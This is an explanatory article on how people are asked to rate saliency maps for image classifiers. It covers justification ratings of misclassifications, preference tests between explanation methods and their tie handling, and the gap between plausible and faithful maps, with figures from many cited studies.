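# User ratings of saliency maps: justification scales, preference tests and quality scores

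## What is a saliency map, and what can people be asked about it?

A saliency map is a picture that shows how important each part of an input is to a model's output. Most saliency maps concern image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list ("husky", "wolf", "fire engine"). The usual classifier is a neural network with millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it put a particular photograph in a particular class. A map that is bright over the animal's head and dark over the background gives a partial answer, which is that the pixels in the head mattered more than those in the background.

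Many algorithms, known in the literature as explanation methods, make such maps, and choosing between them is difficult. When Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, the respondents named 16 different techniques just for scoring input features. Their most common reasons for picking a method were that it was easy to implement or well documented, and that it was popular. Another way to choose is to show the maps to people, called raters, and ask them. The value of their answers depends on how the maps are made and on the exact question the raters are asked.

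### From a class score to a map

For an image x, a classifier computes a score f_c(x) for each class c and predicts the class with the highest score. A final step called softmax usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes the task of an explanation method as giving every pixel a relevance value for its contribution to the score of class c, then laying the values over the image as a heat map. Each map is therefore specific to one image and one class. A photograph of a cat beside a dog has one map for the cat class and another for the dog class, and the two should differ.

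The oldest of the common methods is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. There the size of the weight simply is the importance of the pixel. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score. For the pixel in row i and column j, the map takes the largest derivative, ignoring sign, over the colour channels k:

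M(i,j) = max over k of |∂f_c/∂x(i,j,k)|

A high value means that a small change to this pixel would change the score a lot. The whole map can be computed in one backward pass through the network, the same procedure that computes derivatives during training. Because every pixel has its own value, the map is finely detailed and often speckled.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works further inside the network. A convolutional network turns the image into stacks of feature maps, small grids that record where a certain visual pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer the patterns are fairly abstract (parts of objects, say) but the grid still preserves their location. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of each feature map A_k and averages these derivatives over the Z cells of the grid. That gives one weight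 per feature map:

a_k = (1/Z) · Σ over i,j of ∂f_c/∂A_k(i,j)

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero, because negative cells probably belong to other classes:

L_c = max(0, Σ over k of a_k · A_k)

For VGG-16, a network that many of these studies use, the result is a grid of only 14 × 14 cells, which becomes a smooth blob when stretched to the size of the photograph.

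LIME treats the network as a black box and needs no derivatives. In the version for images by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, software first cuts the photograph into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many altered copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the probability p_c that the classifier gives to class c for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model g that predicts this probability from a list of which patches are present, by minimising

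Σ over copies z of π(z) · (p_c(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the list of ones and zeros for copy z, and π(z) is a weight that grows as the copy gets closer to the original. The model may use only a few patches (ten, in the authors' example of a dog with a guitar). The display keeps the patches with positive weights and greys out the rest, so the map comes out in blocks.

Given the same network and photograph, the three methods produce speckle, a blob and a patchwork, even when all of them work correctly, because they measure different quantities. The first measures the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, the second a weighted total of late-layer activity, and the third the effect of removing a whole patch. They also work at different levels of detail, which the designer chooses. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared several ways of dividing up images in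 a malaria task and found that LIME's explanations changed with the division, although that step doesn't use the classifier. A good part of what a rater sees therefore depends on the method.

All these maps show users where the model is attending but not what it does with the information there, a limit Müller (2024) describes in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no selection of patches can explain the behavior of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

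### Three direct questions

Most studies that collect opinions of explanations use one of three formats. In a justification rating, raters see a photograph that the classifier got wrong and say how far the maps justify the error. Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) used this format in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* because they reasoned that a reliable method gives justifiable explanations even for mistakes. In a preference test, raters choose between different methods' explanations of the same input, as in the large online comparison by Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues in *How Can I Explain This to You?*. A quality score is a number that raters give to a single explanation. The example in the table comes from a related field: in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), raters judged short texts that describe what a single unit of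 a network responds to. In saliency map studies, raters score a heat map in the same way, sometimes on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Format | What the rater sees | Wording in the study | Possible answers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification rating | A misclassified photograph, with one map for the true class and one for the predicted class | "the degree to which the saliency maps justify the misclassifications" | Strongly disagree (1) to strongly agree (5) | Samuel and colleagues |
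| Preference test | An input, the predicted class and two explanations | "which of the two available methods offered a better explanation" | One of the two | Jeyakumar and colleagues |
| Quality score | Ten images that strongly activate a unit, and one description | "Does description accurately describe most of the above 10 images?" | Strongly disagree (1) to strongly agree (5) | *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* |

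In the first and last rows, people use the same five-step scale, a Likert item, to make quite different judgements. Wording also matters within a format. In the preference test of *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which introduced a refinement of Grad-CAM, 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning saw two maps for each of 250 images, knew the class, and picked the map that "best described the object in the image". The researchers counted the votes as a measure of trust in the network, but the question is about the object, and a rater can answer it without considering the network.

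Studies also differ in the answers they allow. If people must choose between two maps, one wins even when both are poor. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey that showed respondents up to six maps of an animal photograph and let them pick none, one or two as the best. Many comparisons keep each method's graphical style, but in this survey's pilot the different styles confused people, so the student who ran it, Zofia Frackowiak, redrew all the maps in one style before the main round.

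### Tests with right answers, and tests without people

An objective user test has answers that researchers can mark as right or wrong. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) gave 64 participants a new photograph and 12 similar examples on which they could see the network succeed or fail. The participants had to predict whether the network would recognise the cat or horse in the new photograph. They were scored on their predictions, not on whether they liked the maps, and earned 50 pence for each correct one. Only half of them saw saliency maps with the examples.

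*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested the same idea with 1,150 participants and a stricter design. People saw explanations while they learned how the classifier behaves, then predicted its decisions on new images without explanations. The researchers withheld the maps during prediction because a map can reveal the decision. If it highlights the cat, for example, the classifier presumably chose "cat".

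Other objective tests check only whether people can read the map. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs with exactly two kinds of object, made a visualisation for one kind, and asked 43 online workers, "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?" Müller's review covers only objective tests. It gathers 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance and leaves out preferences and ratings of trust or visual quality.

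Computed metrics require no raters, or require them only once, in advance. Some are calculated by querying the network. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much each mask changed the class score, and compared those changes with the saliency maps. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement in order and 0 is none, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, a modified input gradient. Grad-CAM's correlation was higher but still weak.

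The other family compares the map with human annotations. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls on the labelled object. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) had ten people outline the region most important for recognising the object in each of 100 photographs, then compared LIME's maps with the outlines pixel by pixel. Recall was 0.58 and precision 0.39, so LIME missed much of what people had marked, and much of what it highlighted lay outside their outlines. Mohseni and Ragan read the low precision as a sign of irrelevant regions in LIME's output. They may be right, but precision would also be low if the network used the background of those photographs and LIME correctly highlighted it. The comparison cannot distinguish between these two cases.

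### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a person would expect or accept. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model relied on. Selvaraju and colleagues define faithfulness as the ability to "accurately explain the function learned by the model". Ribeiro and colleagues require only local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation has to match the model's behaviour near the image being explained.

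In the standard example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students trained in machine learning, including a husky in snow that the classifier had labelled a wolf. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's maps, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

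The map of the misclassified husky accurately shows that the classifier relied on snow, which is an absurd reason to call something a wolf. Seeing this was useful to the students because they had to judge the classifier. If someone had asked them to score the map from 1 to 10 instead, they could sensibly have given it a low score because snow is no reason to see a wolf, or a high score because the map shows exactly what is wrong with the classifier. A map that highlighted the dog's muzzle and ears would probably have pleased more raters, but it would have misrepresented the classifier. Similarly, Mohseni and Ragan expected that people in preference tests would tend to pick the explanation closest to their own logic and background knowledge.

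In this example the researchers knew about the snow because they had planted it. Ribeiro and colleagues did something similar for text. They trained simple classifiers of product reviews that could use at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. For a deep network and an ordinary photograph, nobody knows the true importance of each pixel. It is not even clear that there is a single correct set of values, since changing a pixel slightly and removing a patch are different interventions. Masking experiments provide a rough reference, but it depends on the size of the patch and on what replaces the masked pixels. Stefanowski lists the shortage of benchmark datasets with known correct explanations among the field's open problems.

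The central difficulty with direct ratings is that raters can check whether a saliency map fits the object in the photograph, but not whether it shows which pixels the network used. They have only the photograph, the map and perhaps the predicted class. Expertise is of limited help, since an expert looking at the same screen does not know which pixels the network used either.

### How common user studies are

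Most papers on explanation methods involve no raters. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database and could confirm a test with people in 128 of them, or 0.7%. This share is almost certainly too low, because the search for user studies covered only titles and abstracts, and many papers report theirs in the main text. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 11% claimed a user study, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. In a smaller sample from CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, 19% had a user study. For machine-learning research, a share between one in ten and one in five is more believable.

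The questions in existing studies vary widely. Suh and colleagues noticed that many of the 128 studies essentially had people answer "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or choose between the new method and a clearly worse baseline.

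## Can a saliency map justify a wrong classification?

Wrong classifications are an awkward test for explanation methods because the map has to explain an answer that has no good reason behind it. Samuel and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question, and its results are hard to interpret because "justify" can mean several things.

### The 2021 experiment

Samuel and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to recognise 20 kinds of animal in photographs from the public Animals with Attributes 2 dataset. The network classified 96.6% of photographs correctly, so only about one in thirty could be used as an example of an error. For each error, raters used the five-point agreement scale to judge two maps made by the same method, one for the true class and one for the predicted class. Each survey had 24 questions and drew about 20 to 25 responses. The participants knew some machine learning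 but had no experience with explanation methods.

For each of the nine methods, the table gives the average justification rating and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread around the average.

| Method | How it makes the map | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | Estimates each pixel's share of the score with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit | 3.38 | 1.08 |
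| FullGrad | Combines input gradients with gradients from the layers in between | 3.36 | 1.13 |
| Input gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score for each pixel | 3.26 | 1.16 |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer | 3.22 | 1.18 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | Averages Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the photograph | 3.19 | 1.12 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages input gradients over noisy copies | 3.18 | 1.14 |
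| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | Passes relevance backwards, counting the chosen class as positive and all others as negative | 3.15 | 1.27 |
| DeepLIFT | Compares the network's response with its response to a reference input | 3.13 | 1.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients on a path from a blank image to the photograph | 3.11 | 1.16 |

Every mean is slightly above "neither agree nor disagree" (3). The best and worst methods differ by only 0.27 points, which may be due to chance. The standard deviations are above one point, so raters weren't simply indifferent; many agreed and many disagreed. DeepLIFT's standard deviation of 1.67 would require at least 60% of its ratings to be at the two ends of the scale, so either the method divided raters sharply or the number is a misprint.

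Across methods, ratings were also higher for gorillas and tigers than for humpback whales, pigs and rhinoceroses. Samuel and colleagues take this as a sign that some classes are easier to explain than others. But raters may instead have found some mistakes easier to forgive, whatever the map looked like. No raters judged the same errors without maps, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

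### Four readings of "justify"

The paper words the item in two ways. In the survey, raters judged how far the maps justify the misclassification, which concerns the error. According to the methods section, they judged whether "the explanations are justified for the misclassified image", which concerns the maps. Even the survey's wording has at least four sensible readings:

- The maps make the error understandable: a rater can now see how the network arrived at its answer.
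- The maps show evidence that really supports the wrong class: the highlighted parts do look like that class.
- The maps reveal that the network looked at the wrong thing.
- The error was reasonable: a sensible observer might have made it too. This is a judgement of the network and the photograph, and hardly of the map at all.

Samuel and colleagues mention that bobcats and tigers look similar in their photographs. Suppose a bobcat with dark bars on its legs and flanks stands in long grass, and the network classifies it as a tiger. One method's map for "tiger" is bright on the striped fur, while another's is bright on the grass and dark on the animal. A careful rater could answer as follows.

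| Reading of "justify" | Map on the striped fur | Map on the background |
|---|---|---|
| The error is understandable | Agree: stripes suggest a tiger | Agree, if the rater guesses that the network links long grass with tigers; otherwise disagree |
| The evidence supports "tiger" | Agree: tigers have stripes | Strongly disagree: grass is no part of a tiger |
| The network looked at the wrong thing | Disagree: it looked at the animal | Strongly agree |
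| The error was reasonable | Agree: the coats are similar | Disagree, if the rater goes by the map; agree, if the rater goes by the animal |

The same person could therefore give the background map a 1 or a 5 without being careless or inconsistent. A method's average rating depends partly on how many raters used each interpretation, and nobody recorded that. The fur map scores well under three of the four interpretations, so a method that tends to highlight animals has an advantage whether or not the network used the animal.

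Both kinds of map occur in practice. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) show a leopard that a network labelled "cheetah", with highlights on the spots and body parts that the two cats share. They also show a zebra that the network labelled "fence", with highlights on the blue background and the grassy field. They consider the zebra explanation useful because it revealed that the network had learned a false connection between such backgrounds and fences. A rater who read "justify" as "provide evidence for the wrong class" would have given that explanation the lowest mark.

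Raters who say that a map makes an error understandable can also be wrong about how well they understand it. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested this by showing 150 online workers photographs with their correct labels and asking them to pick the wrong label that the network had given. Workers who also saw visual explanations did roughly 10% worse on average. In a justification rating, people already see the wrong label, and if they know it was "tiger", they can easily take stripes in the image as the reason.

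### Should a faithful map of a bad decision score high?

Suppose masking experiments confirm that the network relied on the grass. The background map is then faithful and the fur map is not, but the fur map still gets the better rating under most interpretations.

Halliwell and Lecue (2020), in *Trustworthy Convolutional Neural Networks*, favor the fur map. They call a saliency map accurate if it covers the object. They sort results into four cases by whether the label is right and whether the map is accurate, and they count only the case where both are true as desirable. In their survey, 29 people chose the map that best highlighted the true class, even for photographs the network had misclassified. By this standard, the background map fails even if it describes the network well.

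The standard makes some sense for Halliwell and Lecue's purpose, which was to train better networks. A network that identifies cats by looking at grass does have a fault, and they say explicitly that they are concerned with errors from the model, not the explanation method. But when the standard is used to compare explanation methods, it lowers a method's score for correctly exposing a bad network. In that comparison, a faithful map of a bad decision should score high, and the network should get the low score. Raters can't record these two judgements separately on a single agreement scale.

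### "Why tiger?" and "why tiger rather than bobcat?"

Part of the trouble is that raters may want a different kind of explanation from the one the maps provide. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pointwise explanations ("why this class?") from contrastive ones ("why this class and not that one?"). In one of its examples, a map that highlights fur texture may help to explain why a dog is a husky and not a shih-tzu, but is irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat. Most saliency methods produce pointwise maps.

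When a rater knows the right answer to a misclassified image, the natural question is contrastive, namely why the wrong class scored higher than the right one. Comparing the "bobcat" map with the "tiger" map can mislead a rater who wants to answer it. Suppose the maps show input gradients, and let t and b be the derivatives of the tiger score and the bobcat score with respect to a single pixel. The effect of that pixel on the gap between the two scores is t − b. If t = 2 and b = 2, the effect is zero. If t = 2 and b = −2, the effect is 4, and the pixel matters a great deal to the choice between the two animals. The usual display ignores the sign, so both pixels are equally bright in both maps and the rater cannot tell them apart.

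Contrastive Excitation Backprop, which contrasts the chosen class with all the others together, came seventh of the nine methods in the 2021 experiment. This is only weak evidence against contrastive maps, because the rater cares about the contrast with one particular class.

Elisha and colleagues also propose a computed test for contrastive maps. In the bobcat case, it would start from a map for "tiger rather than bobcat" and black out the most important 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. If p_bobcat and p_tiger are the network's probabilities and x_α is the photograph with a share α of its pixels blacked out, the score is

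CCS = area under the curve of p_bobcat(x_α) − p_tiger(x_α)

If the map has found the pixels that led the network to choose "tiger" over "bobcat", blacking them out lowers the score for "tiger" relative to "bobcat", and the area is large. For a ResNet-50 network on photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, Grad-CAM scored 22.6 and Integrated Gradients 13.5. The test uses no human raters, so it can't show whether people find the maps convincing. Elisha and colleagues treated the network's top class as the correct answer throughout, so they did not examine misclassifications separately.

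### Do raters respond to the map or to the label?

A rater who sees a bobcat labelled "tiger" can react to the wrong label or to the map, and the label is much easier to judge. Several experiments between 2020 and 2024 provide evidence on which of the two determines the rater's answers. The networks they used are now out of date, but the way people judge probably changes more slowly.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, had 54 people, most of them with some experience of machine learning, play the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's label and a saliency map for each, and judged whether the model was "ready to be sold to customers", from "Definitely Not" (1) to "Definitely" (5). The maps came from the input gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.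 Besides a sound network, the researchers had prepared four faulty cases:

- a network whose last layer they had reset to random values;
- a network that they had trained on random labels;
- a sound network that had to label breeds it had never learned;
- a network that had learned each breed in front of its own background, such as Chihuahuas against blue sky.

Participants firmly rejected the model in the first three cases, nearly always citing the wrong labels and rarely the maps. The background network could still name the breeds correctly, because its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs, so the maps were the main clue that something was wrong. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. With the input gradient, the mean rating was 3.88 for the sound network and 2.35 for the background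 network, and with SmoothGrad it was 3.77 and 1.98. With Integrated Gradients, the background network was rated slightly higher than the sound one, at 3.05 against 2.81.

The maps influenced people mainly when the labels didn't look wrong. Adebayo and colleagues found that participants paid the maps little attention when the labels were wrong, as every label is in a justification rating. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers asked participants about the model, not the map. They also suspect that people relied on the labels because they knew the breeds, so someone who can't tell the breeds apart might have to use the map.

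Ignoring the map may also have been sensible. In a separate test without participants, Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training photographs of birds and dogs the wrong label. They compared the maps of these photographs from a network trained on their wrong labels with those from a network trained on their correct labels. On a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. A rater could hardly have detected the wrong labels from maps this similar.

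### Explanations that make errors look better

Other studies had people rate the classification itself, with and without an explanation. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) used handwritten digits and explained each answer with the three most similar training images instead of a saliency map. For a 6 that the network had classified as a 0, people might see training images of zeros that look like sixes. A control group saw unrelated digits. On a five-point scale, the mean correctness rating for wrong answers was 1.82 with explanations and 1.62 without in the first experiment, and 1.40 and 1.24 in the second. Ratings of right answers did not change reliably.

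The shift is small, and people still knew that the answers were wrong. Two other results from the same experiments matter more for justification ratings. First, explanations had no clear effect on how reasonable participants rated the errors to be. Ford and colleagues suspect that people understood "reasonable" in quite different ways, so reading "justify" as "the error was reasonable" may still leave its meaning unclear. Second, participants rated errors more leniently when errors were more common. In the first experiment, they rated wrong answers at 1.23 when 3% of the items were errors and at 1.99 when 60% were. Samuel and colleagues showed their raters only errors, so those raters may have been even more lenient.

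Kenny and colleagues repeated the idea with photographs and added a highlighted region. Their 163 participants judged 24 misclassified images, each shown next to a similar training image. Half of the images had a box around the region that most influenced the network's classification. The box made no difference overall, but for a few ambiguous images in one of the two sets it raised the mean correctness rating from 2.83 to 3.04. In one of these, the network had labelled a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon", and the box was on a lemon. People who saw the box could reasonably conclude that the network had labelled the lemon instead of the pie.

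That result needs some caution, because the researchers picked out the ambiguous images after seeing the ratings and used a one-sided significance test (p = 0.036). A more robust finding is that the choice of errors influenced ratings more than the explanation did. The two sets of errors differed so much in how correct they looked that, if the researchers had not swapped the sets between groups, boxes would have seemed to raise ratings in one group and lower them in the other.

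*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) found the same imbalance in ratings of the explanations themselves. Its 136 participants read short texts, each with a question and an answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Most participants also saw an explanation. The correctness of the answer had a very strong effect on quality ratings of highlighted-text explanations (a test statistic of 100.7), while the type of highlighting had no significant overall effect (5.1). Both affected helpfulness ratings, but correctness again had a far larger effect. So people rated explanations lower when the answer was wrong, even though every explanation in the study supported the answer it came with.

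Participants who gave an explanation a lower rating did not always reject the answer. Across all conditions, including those without explanations, participants failed to reject 261 of 544 wrong answers. Participants who found the explanations more helpful tended to be worse at judging the answers (correlation of −0.26). Pafla and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, because a good explanation of a wrong answer can persuade people to accept the answer.

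Studies of images have had similar results. *HIVE* (2021) tested Grad-CAM and three other methods, and found that participants generally believed a prediction was correct once they were given an explanation for it. In *EPIC* (2025), participants saw photographs with explanations built from typical parts of training images, and had to say whether the network was right. When it was wrong, they said so in only 45% of cases on one image collection and 29% on another. If "justify" means "make the wrong answer seem right", a high score for a map of an error is therefore a reason for concern.

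### Clearer questions

The simplest remedy is to replace the single item with several statements, each of which has only one plausible reading. For the bobcat they could be worded like this:

| Statement for raters | What agreement would measure |
|---|---|
| "A careful person could mistake this animal for a tiger." (before any map appears) | How forgivable the error is, which depends on the photograph alone |
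| "The highlighted parts look more like a tiger than a bobcat." | Whether the map points to visible evidence for the wrong class |
| "From this map I can tell why the program chose 'tiger' over 'bobcat'." | The rater's sense of understanding the error |
| "This map suggests that the program relied on something it should have ignored." | Whether the map makes the rater suspect a fault in the network |
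| "The highlighted area matches the animal." | Overlap with the object, and nothing about the error |

The last statement is close to the task in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), where people judged only whether a map was well aligned with an object in the picture. The researchers chose this narrow task to limit other influences on people's judgement. People's sense of understanding also needs to be checked, and Shen and Huang's hidden-label task can do this. If people agree that they can tell why the network chose "tiger", they should be able to guess "tiger" before they see the label.

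*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) already separates some of these judgements. In that study, 65 graduate students rated two statements about each map: "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision" and "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification". For a known misclassification, a good map could earn a high rating on the first statement, but nobody should agree with the second. A rater who does agree has probably been persuaded by the map.

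Better wording alone won't stop raters from reacting to the label. To control for that reaction, researchers have to keep the photograph and the wrong label fixed and change only the map. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has a suitable design, although its data are time series and its main task is predicting the classifier's output. Each participant saw heat maps with one of four levels of correctness, from 100% down to 55% overlap with the region that actually separated the two classes. A justification study could vary correctness in the same way, using a network whose reliance on the background is known, and add a group that sees the errors without a map. If the striped bobcat gets the same rating with the right map, a wrong map and no map, the raters were judging the mistake rather than the map.

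## What do people's choices between maps tell us?

In a preference test, a wrong label can't give one method an advantage, because it applies equally to every map on the screen. But choices are relative, so the winning map may still be a poor one.

### From one choice to a full ordering

In most preference tests, researchers run two or more explanation methods on a photograph that a network has classified, and show raters the maps side by side without naming the methods. Raters choose one map or rank the maps, and the researchers add up the answers across all raters and photographs. The tests differ mainly in which answers raters can give.

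The simplest design is a forced choice between two maps. Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, used it with a network that identifies the LEGO bricks in a photograph of a pile. Ten people answered ten questions each. Every question showed a pile with its Grad-CAM map and its LIME map, and participants chose the map that made them trust the system more. They chose Grad-CAM 80% of the time. They could not rate the two maps as equally good or equally useless, so some of these 100 choices may have been little more than guesses. Adding an answer such as "same" or "not sure" avoids this, but researchers then have to decide how to count it.

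When a study compares many methods, raters can choose the best map from the whole set. Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020), in *SS-CAM*, showed ten people with no knowledge of deep learning six maps for each of 250 photographs. The maps came from Grad-CAM and five related methods. Two of these were versions of the researchers' own method, which adds random noise and averages the results to get a smoother map. One of the two versions won with 20.60% of the 2,500 responses. The runner-up had 16.84%, Grad-CAM came last with 9.76%, and 8.84% of the responses were "not sure". If the decided votes had split evenly, each map would have received about 15%.

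Wang and colleagues interpret these numbers as showing a clear superiority in human trust, but the top map leads by less than four points, and nearly four in five responses went to another map or to "not sure". Asking raters to pick only the best map also loses information. A map that every rater finds second best gets no votes, and two similar maps can split votes that either would have won alone. This may have happened to the two versions of SS-CAM, the weaker of which received 14.60%.

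A full ranking keeps this information. In *ODAM*, Zhao and Chan (2023) studied object detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each object they find. For each of 120 correctly detected objects, ten people from a pool of 40 ranked four maps. ODAM is their own method, a variant of Grad-CAM that explains one detected object at a time. D-RISE, another method, covers random parts of the picture and records how the detection changes.

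| Method | First | Second | Third | Last | Mean rank | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 53.8% | 35.4% | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.6 | 80% |
| D-RISE | 35.1% | 29.5% | 17.5% | 17.9% | 2.2 | 61% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 7.3% | 22.2% | 43.1% | 27.5% | 2.9 | 36% |
| Grad-CAM | 3.9% | 12.9% | 30.5% | 52.7% | 3.3 | 23% |

The last column translates the ranks into choices between two maps. Among n maps, the one in place r beats n − r of its n − 1 rivals, so

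win rate = (n − mean rank) / (n − 1)

This assumes that people would choose between two maps in the same way as they rank four. D-RISE was the favourite in a third of the rankings but came last in more than a sixth, which a count of first places alone would not show. Grad-CAM did poorly because raters had to judge how well a map explained the detection of one particular object, and Grad-CAM explains a whole class. When the detector has found one person in a group, for example, Grad-CAM highlights everyone.

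### What happens to the ties

In the Grad-CAM++ test, 13 raters chose Grad-CAM++, Grad-CAM or "same" for each photograph. The researchers converted the 13 answers into shares that add up to 1. For example, if five raters chose Grad-CAM++, four chose Grad-CAM and four chose "same", the shares were 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. Over 250 photographs, Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23. Multiplying these totals by 13 gives the number of votes, which was 1,426 for Grad-CAM++, 729 for Grad-CAM and 1,095 for "same".

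With W wins, L losses and T ties, there are three common ways to turn such counts into one percentage:

- Leave out the ties: W / (W + L) = 66%.
- Count each tie as half a win: (W + T/2) / (W + L + T) = 61%.
- Keep all the votes in the total: W / (W + L + T) = 44%.

Grad-CAM++ won two thirds of the decided votes but only 44% of all votes. If raters had been forced to choose, its share could have been anywhere between 44% and 78%, depending on how the 1,095 undecided votes split. It therefore makes little sense to compare its 66% with the 80% for Grad-CAM in the LEGO study, where ties were impossible. A "same" vote is also ambiguous, because the rater may have found both maps good, found both bad, or seen no difference.

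*Bounded logit attention* (Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer, 2021) also allowed ties. Its method, BLA, gives the network a small module that selects some cells of the last feature maps and discards the others before the network makes its prediction. The saliency map shows the selected cells. In the study, 62 unpaid volunteers compared these maps with three others: Grad-CAM maps, maps from a similar method (L2X-F) that always selects the same number of cells, and BLA maps for a different photograph. The table shows the results beside those for Grad-CAM++.

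| Comparison | Winner | Rival | Tie | Winner's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66% |
| BLA against Grad-CAM | 71% | 14% | 15% | 84% |
| BLA against L2X-F | 53% | 22% | 24% | 71% |
| BLA against a BLA map from another photograph | 79% | 6% | 15% | 93% |

The mismatched map is a useful control that few preference tests include. It looks just like a real BLA map but was made for a different picture. Even so, about a fifth of the answers were for the mismatched map or a tie. Some raters were probably careless, but animals also tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so a map from another picture will sometimes cover them by chance. The control also provides a baseline for Grad-CAM, whose real maps got 14% of the votes against the same opponent, compared with 6% for the mismatched maps.

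Baumhauer and colleagues included the control to check that their method produces meaningful output. It shows that people can tell whether a map belongs to the picture. But a program that outlined the dog without using any network would beat the mismatched map just as easily, so the control can't show whether people can tell that a map belongs to the network. Testing that would require a map of the same photograph from a different network, or from one with random weights.

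### What raters know when they choose

Researchers usually hide the names of the methods so that raters can't favour the new method or the famous one, but the look of the maps can still influence their choices. Anyone who has seen LIME before will recognise its patchwork, and people may like one graphical style better than another.

If the new method's map is always on the left or always comes first, a habit of choosing that position can be counted as a preference for the method. Random placement addresses this problem. Baumhauer and colleagues randomised the positions of the two maps, and Zhao and Chan randomly assigned the labels of the answer options.

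It is harder to decide whether to show raters the predicted class. Most studies show it, because a map explains a particular class and raters can hardly judge the map without knowing which. Cian and colleagues left it out so that a right or wrong prediction would not influence participants' choices. But their photographs contained up to ten bricks, and a Grad-CAM map concerns only one type of brick. Without being told which type, participants could see whether a map highlighted bricks or background, but not whether it highlighted the right brick.

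Labels may also change what people look for. In one task in *HIVE*, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different unnamed class, and had to find the one for the correct class. With Grad-CAM, on photographs that the network had classified correctly, they found the correct map 49.2% of the time when a label told them what was in the photograph and 51.2% of the time without it, although the label should have helped. With groups of about 50 people, a difference this small could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that the label made participants favour maps that fit the object well, which is not always the best clue to the right answer.

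### Choosing between networks

Selvaraju and colleagues kept the explanation method fixed, unlike in the usual comparison, and had people choose between two networks, VGG-16 and the older AlexNet. VGG-16 was known to be better. It scored 79.09 on a standard measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, while AlexNet scored 69.20 on the same set of photographs. From that set, the researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so people couldn't tell from the predictions which network was better.

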